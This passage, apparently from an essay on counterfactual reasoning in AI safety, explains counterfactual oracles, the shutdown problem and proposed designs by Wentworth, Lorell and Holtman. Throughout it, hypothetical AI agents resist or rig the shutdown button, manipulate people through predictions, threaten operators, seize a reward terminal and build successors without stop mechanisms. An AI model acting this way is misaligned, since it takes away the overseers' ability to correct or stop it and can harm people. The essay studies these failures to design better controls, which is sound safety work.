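Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this with 26 imaginary companies. When people can read a prediction, a company's profit is 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would have made 6 and the oracle predicts 6, it makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. For the published prediction to come true, the oracle would have to predict 10.5, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle, a small neural network, learned to predict profits almost perfectly for cases in which nobody saw its answer, but its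 published predictions remained wrong, as the design implies.

That error can be useful. Holtman (2021) points out in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that people who ask about future risks want a warning that leads them to prevent the harm. An oracle that counted a prediction as mistaken when people prevented the harm would have a reason to phrase its warnings so that nobody acted on them.

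The design sets whether anyone reads the answer and leaves everything earlier unchanged. Erasures are random, so conditioning on an erasure gives the same result as intervening to erase the answer.

Without the random device, the system could backtrack from the unread answer to the reason nobody read it. Suppose the staff of an electricity grid read the daily forecast on working days, when demand averages 100 megawatts, but not on holidays, when it averages 70. A system trained only on days when the forecast went unread has data only from holidays, so it may predict 70 megawatts for a working day.

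Random erasure leaves other problems. If people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, the first one predicts a world in which they have read the second one's answer, so Armstrong and O'Rourke rule out asking a second oracle. The automated system must also be able to score the answer. "Will this treatment work?" is a useful question only if doctors test the treatment after an erasure. Finding good questions is hard enough that *Contest* offered $1,000 for them in 2019.

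The safety argument assumes that the oracle can't tamper with the scoring system and optimizes only its reward for the current question. If it also optimized the rewards of later oracles, it could gain by manipulating people whenever its answer wasn't erased. Learning is also slow because the oracle gets useful feedback only from erasures. If the device erases 1% of answers, collecting 500 training examples takes about 50,000 questions.

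Holtman avoids real erasures by simulating them. His oracle predicts what would happen if people saw a blank screen, then shows its answer to the real people. They get an answer every time, but the oracle has to predict how they would react to an erasure when one may never have happened.

### A button that presses itself

An off switch creates a similar difficulty for an AI that acts in the world. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) poses the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves theorems suggesting that agents with some innocent-looking properties will often try to prevent or cause the press, even when they have to give something up to do so.

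In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, Wentworth and Lorell try to solve a simple version of the shutdown problem with two subagents inside one AI. The AI acts, someone presses the button or doesn't, and the AI acts again. Subagent 1's goal is for the AI to do its normal work, and it plans under do(button = unpressed). Subagent 2's goal is for the AI to shut down, and it plans under do(button = pressed). Either subagent can veto an action, and the AI then takes a default action, such as doing nothing.

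Each subagent is sure that its own prediction about the button is right, so they agree in advance that whichever turns out to be right will control the second action. The vetoes also protect the option of shutting down. For example, subagent 2 would probably block the creation of a new AI that could never be switched off. Neither subagent has a reason to interfere with the button, because in both of their models nothing can influence it.

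The interventions are essential here. Suppose an action has a 50% chance of causing visible damage. If there is damage, operators press the button nine times out of ten, and they never press it otherwise. An agent that asks why the button was or wasn't pressed gets very different estimates from one that sets it:

| Assumption | Chance of damage |
|---|---|
| Conditioning on a press | 100% |
| Conditioning on no press | 9% |
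| do(pressed) or do(unpressed) | 50% |

Before the action, this backwards inference is just conditioning, and it makes subagent 1 far too optimistic. It could also give subagent 1 a reason to rig the button so that any failure triggers a press, because "no press" would then guarantee success.

A commenter on the proposal worked through a related case. There are three equally likely scenarios. In the first, people press the button, and in the second they don't, and both are worth 0 to each subagent. In the third, the AI wins a lottery for paperclips and gains control of the button. This is worth 6 to subagent 1 and −6 to subagent 2. The AI has to decide in advance whether it would press the button if it won. The commenter calculated the conditional values, and the last two columns add the values under intervention:

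| Plan if the AI wins | Subagent 1, conditioning | Subagent 2, conditioning | Subagent 1, do(unpressed) | Subagent 2, do(pressed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 0 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Don't press | 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

With conditioning, both subagents prefer not to press, because that puts the winning scenario among the unpressed cases, where subagent 1 wants it and subagent 2 doesn't have to count it. With intervention, the plan makes no difference to either subagent. When someone pointed this out in a reply, the commenter agreed that the calculation had used the wrong kind of supposition.

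The commenter then objected, more convincingly, that both subagents believe the button will move by itself, so neither needs people to be able to reach it. They might even prefer to lock it in a vault, where nobody could cut its wires or block the camera that watches it. Wentworth and Lorell accept that their design gives the AI no reason to keep the button working or the operators alive.

False assumptions about the button can also cost the AI money. Another commenter noted that the AI would bet on the button being independent of the person who presses it. Suppose a stranger sells a ticket that pays $100 if the operator's hand and the button disagree, and the operator will push with probability 45%. Subagent 1 expects the button to stay up regardless, so it values the ticket at $45. Subagent 2 expects the button to go down regardless, so it values the ticket at $55. So they would pay $40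 for a ticket that is almost worthless. One suggested remedy is to add a third subagent that trades using the unaltered model, but nobody in the discussion could say whether this would restore the incentive to influence the button.

Another objection is that subagent 2 might veto every long-term investment, because it expects a shutdown before any investment pays off. One reply is that subagent 2 has its own goals, which need not count the investment as a loss. But somebody has to write those goals, and if the default action already satisfies them, subagent 2 can veto everything and the AI will never do any work.

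The timing of evidence matters here, as it did for the juror. After a real press, subagent 1 sees that the button is down. If it keeps that observation while setting the button to "unpressed", it will conclude that the camera is faulty. The advance agreement is supposed to prevent this by giving control to subagent 2, but it works only if both subagents accept the same evidence of a press.

### A planner that ignores the button

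Holtman leaves the button unchanged and removes its effect on his agent's plan. The agent learns from experience how its environment responds to actions. At each step, it uses this knowledge to build a simulation, which Holtman calls the planning world. It finds the best policy there and carries out that policy's first action in the real world.

In reality, pressing the button permanently switches the agent from "go" to "stop". In the planning world, people can still press the button for the same reasons, but the design holds the agent's mode at "go", so the simulated agent carries on. A press it foresees has no direct downside for the simulated agent, so it has no direct reason to prevent one.

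If the planning world instead kept the rule that a press stops the agent, an agent that conditioned on still running would infer that nobody had pressed the button, perhaps because the operators were satisfied or couldn't reach it. In the earlier example, the estimated chance of damage would again fall from 50% to 9%.

Holtman considers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would realise that the button interferes with its goals. He replies that this confuses the real agent with a simulated one. Only the simulated agent maximises the reward, and the button does nothing in its world. The real agent just copies the simulated agent's actions.

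The reply addresses the direct incentive but not indirect ones. In Holtman's example, the agent considers threatening to kill people unless they help it make paperclips. The simulated people behave like real ones, so the threat may work better if the agent first blocks their way to the button. Holtman suggests that overseers watch for this move. He also adds a limit that stops the agent if its expected reward in the planning world gets too high, which would catch a plan very likely to succeed.

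Because the agent plans as if it will never be stopped, it also doesn't prepare for being stopped. It might open a valve at noon, intending to close it at one o'clock. If someone presses the stop button at half past twelve, the tank overflows. Wentworth and Lorell's second subagent could veto opening the valve, but Holtman's planner has no subagent that considers the case in which the button works. The same gap affects any new agents it builds. Holtman writes that they would probably lack the stop mechanism, and that the general problem of stopping them is unsolved.

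Holtman uses the same method to let people correct an agent's goals. Suppose an agent reads its reward function from a terminal. Making paperclips earns a reward of 10 in the current step, while typing in a new function earns nothing now but 10^10000 in the next step. An agent that plans with the real rules will seize the terminal. Holtman's planning world scores all future steps with the function that is on the terminal today, so the agent gains nothing by typing in a new one. The agent might still turn the terminal into paperclips, because it is made of metal. He recommends placing it far from the factory and giving the agent a cheaper supply of scrap.

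### When a learned model has no variable to set

Designers who draw a causal graph themselves can include a variable called "button", but a model that an AI learns from its sensors may contain nothing that corresponds to it. Holtman allows for planning worlds that are almost black boxes, in which people can interpret the predicted sensor readings but little else.

A model could even ignore the agent's own action. In the agent's records, each action matches the output of the agent's hardware, so the model could predict events from its representation of that hardware instead of from the action the planner supplies. It would fit the records perfectly, just as two different equations fitted the records of the firing squad. But when the planner tried out alternative actions, the model would predict the same result for all of them. Holtman expects random exploration and a preference for simpler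 models to prevent this in most cases.

A button press leaves several traces, such as a hand in a camera image, a voltage in a wire and a line in a log. If a designer changes only the voltage, the model still has an image of an untouched button and may infer a short circuit. This is the same error as the juror's conspiracy, and it happens because evidence that should have changed with the antecedent stayed fixed. Changing the hand as well changes too much, because it alters what the operator did and perhaps why. Wentworth and Lorell list several such problems that they don't try to solve. The subagents must agree with each other and with the operator about what counts as a press, and must still agree after learning new concepts.

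For the oracle, the missing variable is "nobody has read this answer", and a blank screen is only a substitute for it. If the people in the training data saw blank screens only when the computer had crashed, the model may predict that they will call a technician. Holtman suggests either erasing some real answers at random or using records of people who received an answer to an unrelated question. Those people saw a working screen with no information about the question at hand.

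Random tests could help with the button too. If engineers press it at unpredictable times, they can compare the result with the model's prediction under do(pressed). They don't need to understand the model's internals, but they can check only the situations they are willing to create.

A model with readable parts is easier to edit. Holtman imagines a planning world that consists of a list of physical objects. A designer could add a strong barrier around the agent's computer to that list without building a real one. *When AI meets counterfactuals* (2025) examines a similar approach to road accidents, in which an AI turns CCTV footage into a 3D reconstruction and simulates what would have happened if the driver had not been speeding. If the reconstruction has an explicit speed for each car, a user can lower that car's speed without changing the driver. A model that generates a new video from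 the words "the driver was not speeding" might also make the driver older, because it associates speeding with young people. That would be a backtracking inference, and also a stereotype, which *When AI meets counterfactuals* says such simulations must avoid.
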